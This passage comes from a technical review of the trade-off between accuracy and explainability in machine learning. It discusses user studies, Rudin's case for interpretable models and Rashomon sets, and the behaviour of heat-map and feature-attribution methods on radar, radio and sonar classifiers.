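| Deep network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

The network was the most accurate model and had the lowest explainability rating on both tasks, as the usual chart predicts. Linear regression had the lowest accuracy but received only middling explainability ratings, although the chart shows it as the easiest model to explain. Herm and colleagues conclude that the models form three groups for explainability, with the network at the bottom, linear regression and the support vector machine in the middle, and the two tree-based models at the top. They reject the idea of a smooth curve along which accuracy can be traded for explainability.

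Herm and colleagues' HEART results look more like a trade-off than this conclusion suggests. Among the four models other than linear regression, the more accurate a model is, the lower its rating. Herm and colleagues report no significant differences in accuracy among these four, but the tree is more than ten points less accurate than the network. That gap is about 3.7 times the standard error implied by their table of variances, so it is hard to dismiss as chance. The two-point gap between the support vector machine and the network could easily be chance.

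On BRAIN, the random forest equals or beats every model except the network on both measures, so the only real choice is between the forest and the network. The forest's rating is two points higher, but its accuracy is 23 points lower, a loss of about 12 points of accuracy per rating point. On HEART, choosing the tree over the network loses fewer than three points of accuracy per rating point. The accuracy lost by choosing a more explainable model thus depends heavily on the task, and it seems to be greater for images.

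The BRAIN comparison may exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a simpler model, because the simpler models it tested were so weak. Labelling every image "no tumour" would be right 55% of the time. Linear regression did worse than that, and the decision tree did less than three percentage points better. These models received pixels, which make poor features for a tree. A tree that used measurements designed by a radiologist might have scored much higher. The older radar classifiers did not work on single pixels either.

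The ratings also have problems. The students did not see all 100 trees of the random forest, which probably explains why it was rated nearly as high as a single tree. The deep network had no explanation of its own to show, so its low rating follows almost directly from the design of the experiment. It is also unclear whether the step from 2 to 3 on the scale is the same size as the step from 5 to 6. If not, the ratings give the order of the models but not whether they lie on a curve or fall into groups, because stretching part of the scale turns one shape into the other.

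### Adding explanations to the same network

A second experiment by Herm and colleagues kept the BRAIN network and its 89.5% accuracy fixed, and varied only the explanation. The 98 participants gave these median ratings:

| Explanation | Median rating |
|---|---:|
| None | 2 |
| Areas that matter to the trained model in general | 3 |
| How changes to the image would alter the result | 4 |
| Areas of this image that did not matter | 5 |
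| Areas of this image that did matter | 6 |
| Similar images with their predictions | 6 |

One network's ratings therefore spanned most of the range that five types of model had spanned on HEART, while its accuracy stayed the same. Its best ratings were also two points higher than those of the tree and the forest on the same images, although the ratings came from different people. By this measure, the network with a good explanation beats every other model on BRAIN in both accuracy and explainability, and the trade-off there disappears.

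But the students rated how good an explanation seemed, and Herm and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether it was correct. A medical student will probably like a picture that highlights a tumour even if the network was responding to something else in the scan. The experiments also did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone make better decisions. The students were seeing the explanations for the first time and had no time limit, unlike an analyst who has to report on a radar scene within minutes.

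Objective tests can give different results. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) studied people working with models for public policy and did not observe a direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They also did not find interpretable models more explainable than black boxes to the people using them.

Bell and colleagues suggest two reasons. Interpretable models may be less clear than people assume, and additional information about a model may confuse people, so that they do worse on tests of understanding. If people understand a short model no better than a black box, then giving up accuracy for the short model gains them nothing, and they can choose the more accurate black box without the loss of explainability shown in the chart.

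The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Students can prefer the look of a decision tree, as they did in Herm and colleagues' study, and still be no better at answering questions about it. Neither study included experts who had worked with a model for months, and those are the people who would have to certify a radar system.

### What DARPA reported in 2021

DARPA's own programme produced far more user data. *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program*, a 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *Applied AI Letters*, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. It also reports that training a model to produce explanations can raise its performance, which is evidence against the simplest reading of the 2016 chart.

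There is a plausible reason for this. Ordinary training tells a network only the class of each example, whereas training for explanations adds a second target. The program then minimises

L = L_class + λ · L_explanation

where L_explanation measures how far the network's explanation is from one that people have supplied, and λ sets how much this matters. A label tells a radar network that a chip contains a T-72. An explanation might also tell it which pixels belong to the tank, and so discourage it from relying on the grass. Extra information of this kind can help most when training examples are scarce.

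Training on human explanations can also reduce performance if λ is too large or if the explanations leave out something useful. The evidence therefore refutes the idea that every gain in explainability reduces performance, but it does not show that the most accurate network is ever also the most explainable. A network that has learned to produce explanations may still be a black box, and its performance does not show whether those explanations have high fidelity.

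### How researchers state the trade-off now

The chart is still in use. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) redraw it in their survey of the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, with rule sets, decision trees and linear models at the interpretable end and deep networks at the accurate end. They write that accuracy and explainability generally move in opposite directions. In the caption they add that this assumes complex problems, and that simple models achieve competitive results on simpler ones. They are therefore claiming a general correlation for complex problems, which is much easier to defend than the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable.

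Mumuni and Mumuni also describe different trade-offs for different ways of explaining a complex model. Post-hoc explanations usually leave accuracy unchanged, which avoids the loss shown on the chart, but they may not reflect how the model actually produced its output. Building explanations into the model during training makes them more faithful to the model, but the added constraints can reduce accuracy.

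Rossberg and colleagues call the trade-off "contentious". They describe opponents who accept it in theory but say it seldom appears in practice, largely because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability. The lack of a measure also weakens this objection, since without one a trade-off would be hard to observe even if it were common.

In their own experiment, Rossberg and colleagues tried to improve both accuracy and explainability. They used two tables of data, one for predicting whether telephone customers will leave and one for predicting from body measurements whether a person smokes. From the ten features that best predicted each outcome, they kept the five that volunteers had rated easiest to understand, whereas ordinary feature selection would keep the five most predictive. They report that the models remained accurate and the explanations used more familiar terms. This method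 works only when several features in a table carry similar information, so that a clear one can replace an obscure one. The pixels of a radar image chip offer no such choice. Even for the two tables, users have not yet judged whether the new explanations are better.

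## Whether interpretable models can match the accuracy of networks

If even one interpretable model performs as well as the best network on a task, that task does not require giving up accuracy for explainability. Cynthia Rudin argues that such models exist for most real tasks. Her general argument for expecting them is plausible for tabular data such as loan records, but much weaker for radar pixels and radio samples.

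### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2019) makes the case in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. It runs as follows:

1. People cannot rely on post-hoc explanations, which may have low fidelity.
2. On most tasks, many different models perform almost equally well.
3. If there are many such models, at least one of them is probably simple enough to follow.
4. Anyone making high-stakes decisions should therefore look for that model instead of explaining a black box.

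US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built a model that reproduced the program's results, and their model was biased against Black people. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, recount Rudin's objection that the journalists had found one way COMPAS might work but had not established how it does work.

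*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) restates the position that post-hoc explanations are often "unfaithful, incomplete or misleading" and that modern algorithms can find short decision trees and rule sets about as accurate as black boxes. It cites earlier work for the claim about accuracy and reports no new comparison.

Crook and colleagues think Rudin is too pessimistic about explanations. They argue that methods that use a network's internals can be tested for fidelity, and that some pass. An incomplete explanation can also be enough to expose a fault. Even if they are right, an interpretable model of equal accuracy would be preferable, so the more important question is whether one exists.

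### When many good models include a simple one

The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models considered, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the margin that counts as close. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

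Which methods are in the set depends heavily on ε. If F includes every method with a published MSTAR score, and those scores are taken at face value, the lowest error is the best network's 0.05%. With ε at one percentage point, the set includes A-ConvNet, which has an error of 0.87%, but not the best traditional method, which has an error of 2.82%. The traditional method is included only if an engineer accepts a loss of about 2.8 points.

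A large number of good models does not guarantee a simple one. A-ConvNet has about 10³⁵³ equally accurate versions that differ only in the order of their channels, and none is easier to interpret than the others. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and co-authors instead use the Rashomon ratio, which is the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of F. Reordering channels multiplies bad networks as well as good ones, so it does not inflate this ratio. According to Crook and colleagues, the ratio is meant to estimate, before anyone searches for a simple accurate model, whether one is likely to exist.

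That estimate needs an assumption about where the simple models lie. Suppose a share r of all models in F is accurate, and n simple models are scattered through F as if someone had drawn them at random. The probability that at least one simple model is accurate is then

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Even a tiny r can give a probability close to one, because there are so many simple models. For example, a small decision tree could sort radar chips into tanks and trucks by testing one pixel and then, depending on the answer, a second. Each tree contains three tests, the first and one follow-up for each answer. With 7,744 pixels, one brightness threshold per pixel and 16 ways to label the four outcomes, there are 7,744³ × 16, or about seven trillion, such trees. If one in a billion were accurate, the formula would give an expected total of more than 7,000 accurate trees.

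When the tank turns, its bright points move to other pixels. All seven trillion trees are vulnerable to this, so none is likely to work. They are not a random sample of F, so the formula does not apply.

A different assumption can guarantee that the Rashomon set contains a simple model. Suppose that for every model in F there is a simple model that gives a different label on at most a fraction δ of inputs. The simple model closest to f* can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most L(f*) + δ. If δ is no larger than ε, this simple model belongs to the Rashomon set. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, which requires that simple models can already imitate the best network.

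Rudin assumes that Rashomon sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models. Crook and colleagues object that she does not justify either assumption. They add that a decision tree may stop being interpretable if it has to grow very large to make enough fine distinctions.

Even if a simple accurate model exists, finding it can take too long. A computer that checks a million trees a second would need 86 days for the seven trillion above. Allowing one more level of tests would increase the time to about 10¹⁶ years. Better algorithms rule out most trees without checking them, but finding the best tree remains NP-hard. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) say in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that exact search is feasible only when there are not too many features. A table of ten columns meets that condition more easily than a radar image chip does.

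### Why noise helps simple models

Semenova, Rudin and co-authors have also studied why noisy data favour simple models. Part of the reason follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are two classes, and a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong at random. A model with true error L then has a measured error of

L(1 − ρ) + (1 − L)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

Noise therefore shrinks the measured difference between any two models by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. If a network has a true error of 5% and a short tree has 7%, then with ρ = 0.2 their measured errors are 23% and 24.2%. The gap falls from 2 points to 1.2. If ε is 1.5 points, the noise moves the tree into the Rashomon set.

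This helps the user only if the noise is part of the outcome itself. Loan default, for example, depends partly on luck, such as an illness that nobody could have predicted, so the difference in performance really is smaller. But if the true classes are certain and someone has recorded them wrongly, the tree still makes two more errors per hundred cases, even though the wrong labels hide them.

Label errors also affect training. When examples are limited, a flexible model may learn random errors that a seven-leaf tree is too small to fit. The tree can then perform better in practice, as well as scoring closer to the flexible model on a test with label errors.

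Neither effect is likely to help much on MSTAR, because the people who collected the images knew which vehicle they were imaging. Radar and radio measurements do contain plenty of noise, but as that noise grows, every method approaches chance, and a simple model can then match a network only because both perform badly.

### Comparisons on tables of data

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises one of the broadest comparisons of explainable and black-box models, which covered tasks such as medical diagnosis and bankruptcy prediction. According to the article, a more explainable model could replace a black box without losing accuracy for almost 70% of the data sets.

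In the study itself, however, the best black box had a higher F1 score than the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 two-class tables, or 69%. Most of the differences were small, though the black box was far better on a few tables and the interpretable model was far better on a few others. The article may be treating small losses as no loss, but it does not say so.

The researchers allowed interpretable models at most seven elements, such as the leaves of a tree, the rules in a list or the coefficients of a linear model. The black boxes were random forests, support vector machines and neural networks with one hidden layer, along with any tree, rule list or linear model with more than 50 elements. The study therefore measures how much a strict limit on size reduces accuracy. It provides little evidence about deep networks, since it did not include any.

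The study's method may also slightly favour the black boxes. The researchers picked the best model on each side by its score on the test data, and the side with more candidates has more chances of a lucky score. They tried up to six kinds of black box and three kinds of interpretable model.

The study offers some support for the argument about noise. The gap between the small models and the black boxes tended to be smaller on tables with more irrelevant information, and larger on tables whose classes were harder to separate with a straight boundary. The researchers also narrowed the gap by training the small models on the best black box's predictions instead of the original labels, which made the small models slightly more accurate on average. This may have helped because the black box had already filtered out some of the noise.

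Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, provide a more precise comparison as a side result of their work on scoring explanations. Their interpretable model is additive. It draws one smooth curve for each feature, reads off the height of each curve, and adds the heights:

score = a₀ + a₁(x₁) + a₂(x₂) + … + aₚ(xₚ)

A person can print the curves and work out any score by hand. The researchers compared this model with random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines over 20 splits into training and test data. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

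| Model | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black boxes, average of four kinds | 0.917 | 8.3% |
| Additive model with curves | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 11.7% |

Replacing straight lines with curves removes half of the linear model's disadvantage. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The black-box figure is an average, so the best black box on each table may be further ahead. It is also debatable how interpretable the additive model is on the widest table, whose 57 features would need 57 curves.

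The same experiment partly supports Rudin's view of explanations. Selbæk and Hammer converted a black box's Shapley values, which divide its output among its inputs, into one curve per feature, then added up the curves to make predictions. These predictions had an AUC of 0.895, about the same as the additive model's. Someone who explains a black box with one curve per feature therefore learns roughly as much as they would from an additive model. The black box itself still predicts better because it uses interactions between features, which the curves leave out.

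The popular example of COMPAS does not show that a simple model can match a deep network. INSEAD Knowledge says that COMPAS is no more accurate than a simple model using only age and criminal history. But Doboszewski and Elder point out that COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and that its documentation suggests it is not especially complex. The INSEAD article also gives a more relevant example, a model for predicting loan default that an ordinary bank customer could understand. It was less than 1% less accurate than a comparable black box.

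### Pixels and radio samples

Each column in these tables holds a meaningful variable that someone chose to record, such as age or blood pressure, and a model can often use it on its own. A model can learn very little from a single pixel or radio sample without combining it with others.

A radio example shows why this matters. Some transmitters send a 0 by keeping the phase of the wave the same and a 1 by reversing it. If two successive samples, x₁ and x₂, are each +1 or −1, then the pairs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) mean 0, while (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) mean 1. In this example, all four pairs are equally likely.

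An additive model gives each pair the score a₁(x₁) + a₂(x₂). The scores of the two pairs that mean 0 add up to

a₁(+1) + a₂(+1) + a₁(−1) + a₂(−1)

and so do the scores of the two pairs that mean 1. Whatever curves we choose, the two classes have the same average score, and with two pairs on each side the AUC is exactly 0.5. All the information is in the interaction. Yet if an engineer adds one column containing the product x₁x₂, its value is +1 for every 0 and −1 for every 1, and a single threshold separates the classes perfectly.

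Rudin would say that the way to find interpretable models is to study the problem, design better features, and try again. That works in this example because the engineer knows how the transmitter encodes its data. Crook and colleagues doubt that it works everywhere, because they believe some tasks contain hidden patterns, which are complicated combinations of inputs that help with prediction but that nobody can write down in a simple form.

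They give two reasons why people may be unable to design the necessary features. First, people reason about high-level things such as turrets, while the computer receives pixels, and describing a turret in terms of pixels is difficult even for someone who recognises one at once. Second, there may be too many useful features to write out by hand. As evidence, they cite image recognition and language processing, where researchers spent decades on designed features and on general methods for extracting simple ones, but performance was inadequate until deep networks learned their own features from large amounts of data.

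This history is good evidence that designing features for images is hard, but it doesn't prove that no interpretable model could succeed. Researchers may not have tried hard enough, and they had less reason to keep trying once networks worked. Rudin also suspects that many hidden patterns are accidental regularities in the training data. That suspicion is reasonable for MSTAR, where a classifier can identify vehicles from the background alone. Crook and colleagues reply that networks often generalise well even when they have more parameters than training examples.

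In the medical experiment by Herm and colleagues, the network's lead over the decision tree was three times as large on brain scans, which the models received as pixels, as on a table of named heart measurements. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ in other ways too, but the result fits the view that a small tree needs meaningful inputs.

On radio signals, networks also beat boosted trees with designed features, though those trees were not interpretable either. The radar evidence supports Rudin more. The best traditional method on MSTAR works directly on pixels, and a person can largely follow it because it resembles a matched filter. A single pixel means little here too, but the method combines all of them using knowledge of radar.

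That method still makes more errors than A-ConvNet, and it depends on having stored the right vehicles in the right positions. Whether the method would come as close on the 40 vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR is unknown.

Physicists are divided as well. Doboszewski and Elder quote particle physicists who expect a trade-off between performance and interpretability whenever a neural network is involved. They also cite a study in which machine learning produced catalogues of about the same quality as existing ones made by statistical modelling and fitting.

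### Sending hard cases to a black box

An engineer does not have to use the same model for every input. Schwartz and colleagues train decision trees that label some inputs themselves and send the rest to a black box. The tree also makes the decision to send an input on, so a person can see why it happened. Training looks for the tree that minimises

R + λU

where R is the error of the tree and black box together, U is the share of inputs that go to the black box, and λ is the price of each input that goes without an interpretable label. A high λ keeps more inputs in the tree, and a low one allows more accuracy.

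Suppose 200 training chips reach one leaf of a radar decision tree, and each chip sent to the network adds a penalty of λ = 0.05 errors. Sending all 200 then adds a penalty of 10 errors. If the leaf's label is wrong for 30 chips and the network is wrong for 6, the total for sending them is 6 + 10 = 16. This is less than 30, so the chips should go to the network. If the leaf's label is wrong for only 12 chips and the network is wrong for 3, the total is 13, which is more than 12, so the chips should be classified by the tree.

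Schwartz and colleagues tried three ways to train such trees on 15 real data sets. One simple method is to grow an ordinary tree and then choose which leaves should pass on their inputs. The average errors of the three methods were within 0.6 percentage points of one another, so the simple method is usually good enough.

They also tested the idea on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, so the result applies to radar only by analogy. One model converted each photograph into named concepts, and a decision tree up to eight levels deep used yes-or-no versions of those concepts to identify the species. It sent difficult photographs to a black box that worked from the raw data. The combination was as accurate as a standard system that feeds the concepts to a network with 60,000 parameters, and the tree gave a complete rule for 57% of the photographs.

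These rules start from the concepts, though, and the step from pixels to concepts may itself be a black box. In a radar version, an analyst could check that the tree had classified a vehicle as a tank because it had a turret, but not how the system had detected a turret. The analyst would also get no readable rule for the inputs that the tree passed on, which are likely to be the difficult ones.

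### The cost of building an interpretable model

Zhong and colleagues give secrecy as a reason to use a black box even when an interpretable model is equally accurate. A lender that gives true reasons for its decisions also helps competitors copy its model, so it may prefer a black box with unreliable explanations.

One proposal is for lenders to give applicants reasons that are true but narrower than the model's rule. If the rule is to refuse anyone with an income below $5,000, the lender could tell a 19-year-old applicant that it refuses people with incomes below $5,000 who are 20 or younger. Everyone who fits that description is refused, but the applicant does not learn that age is irrelevant. The developers of a target recogniser may also want to avoid revealing its rules, since an opponent who learns them also learns what to disguise.

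A more general drawback of interpretable models is the labour they require. Doboszewski and Elder accept for the sake of argument that these models can be as accurate as black boxes, but observe that experts must then build considerable subject knowledge into them. They argue from the nature of the task, without measuring the hours involved, that the trade-off is between interpretability and the specialist work needed to achieve it.

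Expert time matters for the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes, because its researchers already collect data faster than they can analyse them. An image published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Planned extensions would increase observing from about a week a year to about three months, and later to the whole year. Neural networks are attractive here mainly because they speed up analysis, and a method that needs more expert time would add to the delay.

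Expert knowledge can also be wrong. PRIMO, which produced a sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, does not use a deep network, and its type of algorithm is not usually considered opaque. But it learned what black holes look like from physical simulations. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, no single simulation of this kind passes all eleven tests that astronomers have set, and they can't tell which assumption is at fault. A readable algorithm trained on such simulations would inherit the problem, and a radar classifier trained on computer models of vehicles runs the same risk.

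Black boxes also require experts, though often at a later stage. In one project that Doboszewski and Elder describe, volunteers marked asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images, and a network trained on their work found 2,487 further candidates. Scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that researchers can trust a black box without understanding it if they have independent ways to check its results, and that they then have little need to insist on an interpretable model.

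This conclusion is harder to apply to target recognition. Misidentifying an asteroid harms nobody, and an astronomer can take days to check the result. An analyst with a few minutes to report on a radar scene may have no second source of information about a vehicle. For that analyst, an interpretable model could be worth the extra months of work if it is accurate enough to use.

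## Explaining a finished network with heat maps and feature scores

Post-hoc methods explain a trained network without changing it, so they do not reduce its accuracy. They score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the label. For an image, the scores form a heat map. However, as Rudin objects, these explanations may not accurately reflect how the network produced the label. Different methods can give different maps for the same network and image.

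### Scores from slopes

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the class score f with respect to each input:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Heat maps often show the absolute value of the gradient, called saliency. In a ReLU network, the gradient map for a radar chip shows the weights of the linear function that the network applies around that chip, so the map is exact only until a change to the chip switches some unit on or off.

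A slope describes what a small change would do, which can differ from what the input has already done. Take a network with one input that computes

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though this input raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. It also affects another common score, the input multiplied by the gradient, since 2 × 0 = 0.

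Integrated gradients solves this by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no evidence, to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the inputs along the path are 2α. The slope is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in output. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of feature scores on tabular data, uses 50.

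The result depends on the baseline. If the path starts at x′ = 1, where the output is already 1, the same method gives the same input a score of 0.

### Scores from a hidden layer

Grad-CAM works on the channels of a hidden layer, usually the last convolutional one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies it to medical images for malaria diagnosis, gives the weight of channel k as the average slope of the class score y over the channel's Z positions:

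αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the channel's value at position (i, j). The heat map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), stretched to the size of the input. Saturation affects this method too, because it computes all its slopes at a single input.

The map can also be coarse. A-ConvNet's last hidden layer has only 3 × 3 positions, so its Grad-CAM map has nine cells. Each cell takes its input from a 72 × 72 pixel patch of the chip, and neighbouring patches are offset by 8 pixels. All nine patches therefore contain the central 56 × 56 pixels, where the vehicle is. A bright cell in the corner of the map could be a response to the grass in that corner or to the vehicle in the middle.

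Averaging the slopes can remove a channel from the map. If the class score adds the channel's value at one position and subtracts it at another with equal weight, the two slopes cancel.

### Scores from covering parts of the input

Occlusion covers one region at a time and records how far the class score falls. LIME covers many random combinations of regions and fits a weighted sum to the results. If zⱼ is 1 when region j is visible and 0 when it is covered, LIME chooses the numbers b to minimise

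Σ π(z) · [f(z) − b₀ − b₁z₁ − … − b_M z_M]²

where the sum runs over the altered images and π(z) gives more weight to those closest to the original. The score of region j is bⱼ.

Shapley values use every combination. With M regions, the value of region j is

φⱼ = Σ_R [|R|! (M − |R| − 1)! / M!] · [f(R ∪ {j}) − f(R)]

where R runs over all sets of the other regions, |R| is the number of regions in the set, and f(R) is the output when only those regions are visible. This amounts to uncovering the regions in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when region j appears.

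Suppose a network responds to a vehicle and its shadow by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − v − s), where v is 1 if the vehicle is visible and 0 if not, and s is the same for the shadow. The output is 1 if either is visible. When both are visible, occlusion gives each a score of 0, because covering one leaves the output at 1. The Shapley calculation gives each a score of ½, because it averages over both orders of adding them, and whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 while the second adds nothing.

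Twenty regions have more than a million combinations, so programs have to approximate Shapley values. KernelSHAP fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but chooses π so that the scores approach Shapley values. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over several noisy baselines.

### Nine methods on six radar networks

Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories applied nine such methods to six networks in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024). They trained the networks on SAMPLE and used the methods to explain the labels the networks gave to its real test images. The networks ranged in size from ShuffleNet to VGG16, which has 134 million parameters, and their accuracy ranged from 87.3% to 94.0%.

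Nobody knew the correct heat map for any of the chips, so the researchers measured four properties that a good map should have.

| Property | Measurement | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Alter random sets of pixels and correlate their total scores with the fall in the class score | High |
| Robustness | Alter the image slightly and measure how much the map changes | Low |
| Complexity | Use the Gini index to measure how far the scores concentrate on a few pixels | High |
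| Randomisation | Compare the map with one for a randomly chosen class | Low similarity |

No method did best on every measure. Saliency had low faithfulness for all six networks, although its scores were well concentrated. Feature ablation, which replaces small patches in turn, appeared faithful for all six, which is not very surprising because both the method and the faithfulness test replace pixels and record the change in output. Deconvolution, which passes activity backwards through the network's filters, appeared faithful only for the two EfficientNets. MNASNet, a small network, scored poorly with most methods but much better with input times gradient. A tester therefore can't choose a method from a general ranking and assume it will work on a new network.

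The researchers also divided the chips into target, shadow and background to see where the high scores fell. For VGG16 they fell mostly on the target, while for MNASNet the difference between target and shadow was less clear. On a chip of an M35 truck, all nine methods highlighted the same bright spot at the tip of the vehicle. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because Bauer and colleagues found that methods of similar design tended to produce similar maps.

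### What "absent" means in a radar image

Many of these methods used a black image as the baseline. Black can plausibly represent missing information in a photograph. In a SAR image, however, a value of zero means that almost no echo came back, as in a shadow, and a vehicle's shadow carries information about its shape.

Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline, a black shadow pixel scores zero however the network uses it. Occlusion with black has the same effect because it leaves a black shadow unchanged. Bauer and colleagues point out this limitation, which weakens their finding that most of the networks rely more on the target. They suggest deconvolution, saliency or input times gradient for studying shadows. Input times gradient is a poor choice, though, because it multiplies by the pixel's own value and so also gives a black pixel a score of zero.

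*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites earlier work in which zero baselines gave poor and unreliable results and baselines such as the average image did better. In radar, an average image is not neutral either, because it would leave a smooth grey patch on the chip where real ground would show speckle.

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) covered squares of radar images of floods in five ways to measure how much the choice matters. Their network labels each pixel of a satellite image as water or background. Calm water looks dark to radar, so covering a field with the darkest value in the image makes it look like a lake.

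| What replaced the square | Parts that seemed to matter |
|---|---|
| The lowest value in the channel | Nearly everything, with background usually above water |
| The average background value | Varied by scene; water supported the prediction in some and counted against it in others |
| A value typical of nearby pixels | Much as for average background, but less clear-cut |
| A patch from another image | Much as for average background, with stronger contrast |
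| The same pixels, shuffled | Edges between water and background |

The network and the images were the same throughout. The size of the squares mattered too, because a large square over a narrow river combines the effects of water and land in one score.

Schlegel and Hänsch then checked the maps by deleting regions in order of importance and measuring the overlap between the predicted and true water. With maps made using the lowest value, the overlap stayed near 0.8 out of 1 as the top-ranked regions were deleted and fell sharply only when the deletions reached the water, which showed that those maps had ranked the wrong regions first. In scenes with very little water, maps made using the average background value did much better, with the overlap falling to about 0.3 after the first 10% of deletions.

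Even this check depends on how one deletes a region. The researchers first tried noise, but the network labelled the noisy patches as water. They then replaced water with average background and background with average water, which is possible only when there are two classes and someone knows what each looks like. A tank is harder to replace, because black would look like a larger shadow and grass would leave a shadow with no vehicle.

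### Speckle and decibels

Speckle makes single pixels of a heat map unreliable. The standard deviation of the magnitude over uniform grass is about 52% of its mean. If the network's gradient is the same for every grass pixel, the input-times-gradient map has the same relative variation. Averaging over 25 independent pixels reduces this to about 10%, so the total for a region is more reliable than an isolated hot spot.

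Engineers often convert radar images to decibels, a logarithmic scale, before training. This changes the heat map even if the classifier makes the same decisions. If the network receives u = ln x instead of x, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂u = x · ∂f/∂x

The gradient map of the logarithmic image is therefore the input-times-gradient map of the original. If the slopes with respect to x are equal, a metal corner 100 times as strong as the grass gets the same gradient as the grass on the original scale, but 100 times the gradient on the logarithmic scale. A baseline of zero also changes meaning, because the logarithm of zero is not finite and u = 0 stands for a magnitude of one, which is an ordinary echo. Anyone comparing two radar heat maps needs to know how each image was scaled.

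### Phase in radio samples

The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) describes scoring individual I and Q samples, whole symbols or short stretches of time in radio signals. It recommends testing these scores for fidelity, for stability as the noise and radio channel change, and for agreement with the parts of a signal known to distinguish its modulation.

Phase needs special care. Consider a sample with I = 1 and Q = 0. A small change in I alters its strength, and a small change in Q alters its phase. If the output responds only to phase, the slope might be 0 for I and 1 for Q. Input times gradient then gives

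1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

even though the phase of this sample affects the label. The slope with respect to phase, I · ∂f/∂Q − Q · ∂f/∂I, is 1 and shows the effect. A baseline of silence doesn't solve the problem for integrated gradients, because the path from zero to the sample changes its strength while its phase stays fixed.

Some networks treat I + jQ as a single complex number. *DeepCSHAP* (Eilers and Jiang, 2024) adapts several explanation methods to them. The gradients in these networks are also complex, but a heat map needs one real number for each input. Taking the magnitude loses the sign, so evidence for a class looks the same as evidence against it. Adding the real and imaginary parts can make them cancel, as 1 and −1 do. Shapley values avoid this choice when the network's output is real, because they are averages of differences between outputs.

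*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) uses Shapley values to protect a modulation classifier from signals designed to fool it. The researchers found it difficult to choose one reference signal that suits every case, and averaging over many references takes a lot of computation. They also assume that, without an attack, the received samples generally all support the correct label. A negative score would then suggest interference, but it would not prove an attack, because ordinary noise can also move a sample towards the wrong class.

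Text is another form of post-hoc explanation. *Seeing Radio* (2026) fine-tunes vision-language models on pictures of radio signals, then asks them to justify their labels. One model correctly identified an FM signal and gave a sensible reason based on the signal's structure. Its training included no example explanations, and the researchers leave checking the reasons against the visual evidence to future work. A sensible reason could come from general knowledge about FM and have little to do with how the model chose the label.

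### Reading a spectrogram

A heat map can highlight a patch of a spectrogram, but a person still has to work out what made the sound. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a small network that sorts ships into four classes. The network's F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.71 on held-out recordings. They averaged the heat maps for each class over time to get a profile of importance by frequency. The profile for passenger ships had a strong peak at very low frequencies, the profile for tugs showed more reliance on low to middle frequencies, and the profile for tankers was broader.

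Soti and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses different parts of the spectrum for different classes. The sounds it uses are harder to identify. If a spectrogram has 128 equal bands up to 8,000 Hz, each band is about 62 Hz wide, so a generator's 50 Hz hum, the lowest propeller noise and the low-frequency noise of a particular stretch of water would all fall in the same band. The researchers report no test of the maps' fidelity and included only correct predictions, although a developer would probably learn more from the mistakes.

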